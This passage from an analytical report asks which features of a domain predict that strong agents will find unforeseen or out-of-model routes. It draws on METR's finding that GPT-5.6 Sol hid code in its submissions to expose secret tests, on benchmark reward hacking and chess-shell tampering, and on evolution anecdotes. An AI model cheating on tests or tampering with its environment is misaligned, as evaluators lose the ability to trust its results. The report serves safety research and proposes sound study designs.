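It held less well when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Throwing out the runs with cheating would have left no data on several long tasks. METR does not trust any of these numbers as a measure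 of capability. The results suggest that cheating was common where tasks were long, though long tasks are also hard.

### Surprises from weak searches

All of these agents are fairly capable, but *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories about digital evolution, a kind of search that involves no understanding and that Thompson used on his circuits.

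In one story from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One program had evolved to play on very distant squares. Its opponents expanded their stored boards to include them, ran out of memory, crashed and lost the match. The program had found an out-of-model route in a close relative of tic-tac-toe, using only legal-looking moves and the limited memory of its opponents' computers.

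Another group evolved ways for a six-legged robot to walk with damaged legs. They sorted these by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and assumed that walking with no foot ever on the ground was impossible. The search found a way: the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was an unforeseen move, because the robot used its ordinary joints. It is also one of the few cases in which researchers listed every category in advance and marked one as empty.

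A third search played the Atari game Q\*bert. It found a sequence of moves that finished the first level but made the game start blinking and award points without end. It scored nearly a million, against a previous best of about 24,000. The researchers couldn't say why it worked, and the original developers, who had made a different version of the game, hadn't known of the bug either. Neither group would have had reason to expect a record score if they had seen the moves beforehand, so the route was unrecognisable, even though the game has short rules and people had played it for decades.

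Between them, these weak searches found all three kinds of unlisted route, though each had many attempts and a score after every one.

### Eight cases against five criteria

The table below is this report's own, and so are the judgements in it. It sets the five criteria against eight cases from earlier sections. Each cell gives the verdict under the criterion and whether it turned out right (✓) or wrong (✗). "Rich" counts as a prediction that a strong agent will find an unlisted route, and "narrow" as a prediction that it won't. The verdicts follow crude versions of the criteria:

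- Size: rich if a person could never check every position.
- Rules: rich if people don't know all the rules.
- Outside layer: rich if the agent can affect, predict and use a cause that the model leaves out.
- Composition: rich if nothing limits how far actions can build on one another.
- Headroom: rich if much better play than the best human play is possible.

| Case | Unlisted route? | Size | Rules | Outside layer | Composition | Headroom |
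|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | None | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ |
| Nim with fifty large heaps | None | Rich ✗ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ |
| Checkers, for someone with the proof | None that wins | Rich ✗ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ | Narrow ✓ |
| Go | Unforeseen move | Rich ✓ | Narrow ✗ | Narrow ✗ | Narrow ✗ | Rich ✓ |
| Mathematics (problem 1196) | Unforeseen move | Rich ✓ | Narrow ✗ | Narrow ✗ | Rich ✓ | Rich ✓ |
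| Verified software | Out-of-model | Rich ✓ | Narrow ✗ | Rich ✓ | Rich ✓ | Unclear |
| Chess with a command shell | Out-of-model | Rich ✓ | Narrow ✗ | Rich ✓ | Rich ✓ | Rich ✓ |
| Persuasion by text chat | None seen | Rich ✗ | Rich ✗ | Narrow ✓ | Rich ✗ | Rich ✗ |
| **Correct** | | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 7 |

Knowing the rules is the worst predictor. It was right only in the three cases where no unlisted route turned up, and it gave a false "narrow" in all four domains where one did. For safety, a false "narrow" is worse than a false "rich". Size never gave a false "narrow", but only because it classes everything except tic-tac-toe as rich, which is little better than having no criterion.

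Headroom seems to predict best, but the comparison favors it because headroom was often known only in hindsight. People learned how much room Go had above human play when AlphaGo passed them, and we learned from the persuasion experiments that elite debaters could be beaten. A team judging beforehand would often have had to leave the headroom column blank, as it is for verified software.

The remaining differences are too small to mean much. Four of the eight cases had unlisted routes. Tossing a coin for each case would get four right on average, and six or more about 14 per cent of the time. With five coins, the chance that at least one gets six or more right is about 54 per cent. The table can't show whether outside layers or composition is the better predictor, or whether either beats guessing.

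### Different criteria for different kinds of route

A more plausible hypothesis is that the criteria predict different things. Irregularity would lead to unforeseen moves, outside layers that an agent can use would lead to out-of-model routes, and unknown laws would lead to unrecognisable routes. Composition would multiply all three. The hypothesis uses irregularity instead of size because Nim is large but has a short winning rule.

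| Case | Irregular? | Usable outside layer? | Unknown laws? | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical tic-tac-toe | No | No | No | None | None |
| Nim | No | No | No | None | None |
| Checkers | Yes | No | No | Unforeseen moves | None that wins |
| Go | Yes | No | No | Unforeseen moves | Unforeseen move |
| Mathematics | Yes | No | No | Unforeseen moves | Unforeseen move |
| Verified software | Yes | Yes | No | Unforeseen moves, out-of-model routes | Out-of-model routes |
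| Chess with a shell | Yes | Yes | No | Unforeseen moves, out-of-model routes | Out-of-model route |
| Persuasion | Yes | No | Yes | Unforeseen moves, unrecognisable routes | None seen |

Every unlisted route that turned up was of a kind the hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis was wrong in four cases, and in each of them fewer kinds of route turned up than it predicts.

Irregularity fails to predict the results in checkers and verified software because both are irregular, but somebody had proved a bound. In verified software, Fonseca and colleagues found bugs around the proved logic but none in it. Irregularity therefore predicts unforeseen moves only where nobody has a bound on the result, so both halves of Yudkowsky's definition are needed. In the chess experiment, the researchers were watching for tampering, so they could have missed a clever new chess plan. The prediction fails most clearly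 for persuasion. Nobody knows the laws of the human mind, yet the AI won with a familiar strategy, presenting a large number of facts.

The part about outside layers has the best support, because researchers have tested it by removing layers while keeping the tasks the same. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating nearly vanished. When Thaman removed the stray answer files and tightened other access, exploits fell by 88 per cent, from about 6.5 per cent of runs to under 1 per cent, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

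That result also fits the idea that composition multiplies the effect of access. Thaman's tasks still had many steps after the hardening, but the number of steps mattered little with few shortcuts left to combine. An additive effect would fit about as well, and none of these studies varied both length and access finely enough to tell the two apart. Composition isn't necessary either, since the ring attack beat KataGo even though Go has a finite board.

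The claim about unknown laws has the least support. No case in the table contains an unrecognisable route, so the table can't confirm it, and the examples from outside the table count against it. Q\*bert is a computer program, and physicists understood the electronics in Thompson's chip well enough. Yet nobody looking at the winning joystick moves, or at a wiring diagram with a few disconnected cells in it, would have expected them to work. In both cases the observer knew the laws but lacked particular facts about the program or the chip.

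Changing the hypothesis to say that missing facts lead to unrecognisable routes would make it true by definition, so it would predict nothing. A useful version would have to name something a team can check beforehand, such as whether anyone has read all the code or measured the actual device.

### Why the table may mislead

Lehman and colleagues put out a call for anecdotes and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection from 90 submissions. Runs that went as expected were left out. If there had been 10,000 projects in the field and one in a hundred had produced a surprise, the call could have drawn 100 good stories even though 99 per cent of projects produced no surprise. Such stories show that weak searches can find unlisted routes, but not how often they do or whether rich domains produce more of these routes than narrow ones. The eight cases in the table have the same problem, since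 each was chosen to illustrate something.

Undetected cheating has the opposite effect. METR checked one set of runs with a search for suspiciously high scores, which found three cheating runs, and an AI monitor, which found four. Two runs were in both groups, making five in all. If the methods miss runs independently, the most likely total is about $3 \times 4 / 2 = 6$. If some kinds of cheating escape both methods, the total is higher.

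Few people listed the routes they expected in advance, and without such a list, "unlisted" means that somebody says they were surprised. Lehman and colleagues call surprise subjective and warn that hindsight bias leads readers to underrate it, because a route looks obvious once someone has explained it. They ask readers to trust the experimenters, who are "in general well-situated" to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but a researcher with a good story to tell also has a motive to remember being more surprised than they were.

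Thaman first wrote a list of six categories of exploit, then checked it with a manual review of 50 runs that the software had passed as clean. The review found no exploits, but even if 5.8 per cent of the clean runs had contained one, a sample of 50 would have missed them all one time in twenty. Since the software flagged about 6.5 per cent of runs before the hardening, the check can't rule out that the list missed nearly as many exploits as it caught. Thaman notes that future models may use strategies outside the current rules.

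The eight cases cannot separate the effects of the criteria, because the criteria overlap. Five yes-or-no criteria allow 32 combinations, and the cases cover only six or seven. Nim and checkers get the same verdict in every column. The verdicts for outside layers and composition agree in six cases, partly because a command shell provides both.

**It may be clear only afterwards that a domain had an unmodelled outside layer.** Even a careful person judging the Texas tournament in advance would have listed an infinite board, a few rules and no outside layer, and would have missed the opponents' memory. Yudkowsky allows for this in his radio example, where the program's options turn out only "in retrospect" to have included the outside world. Every success in the "Outside layer" column was recorded by someone who already knew how the case ended.

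### A study that would do better

Most of these problems have known remedies from medicine and psychology, where researchers register their predictions before collecting data and separate the people who make the judgements from those who see the results.

The study would begin with pairs of domains that differ in only one respect, as when Roth and colleagues added a file system to Wordle without changing the game. A fuller design would cross three features: a regular or irregular game, the presence or absence of an outside layer, and short or long chains of actions. The eight combinations would separate the effects of layers from those of composition. The layers would have to be ordinary parts of real software without planted shortcuts, because whoever plants a shortcut has already listed it.

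One group would then apply each criterion, using written rules and without seeing any results. A second group would list the routes and seal the list. Several agents, from weak to strong, would work on every domain, and the study would count every run, including the unremarkable ones. Instructions not to cheat would have to be left out or kept the same throughout, since the study is about what agents can find.

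To test for unrecognisable routes, a third group would read each agent's plan in full before anyone ran it and estimate how likely it was to work. Plans that succeeded after the group gave them little chance would count as unrecognisable. This would also measure how well human review works, which is directly useful in practice. The group would need to see many plans that fail, so that its members couldn't score well by predicting success every time.

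The number of domains matters more than the number of runs, because we would learn little about other games from a thousand games of Wordle. If unlisted routes turned up in 5 per cent of the domains without some feature and 15 per cent of those with it, a study would need about 140 domains of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Roth and colleagues used 21 games in their main comparison, and Pan and colleagues used four simulations.

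The study still could not include an agent much stronger than any that exists. Researchers could partly work around this by using weaker observers, for instance by asking club players to list what a top Go program might do, or new programmers to review an expert's plans. They would also have to assume that results from these skill gaps carry over to experts facing a far stronger AI, which is the assumption a safety team would most want to check.
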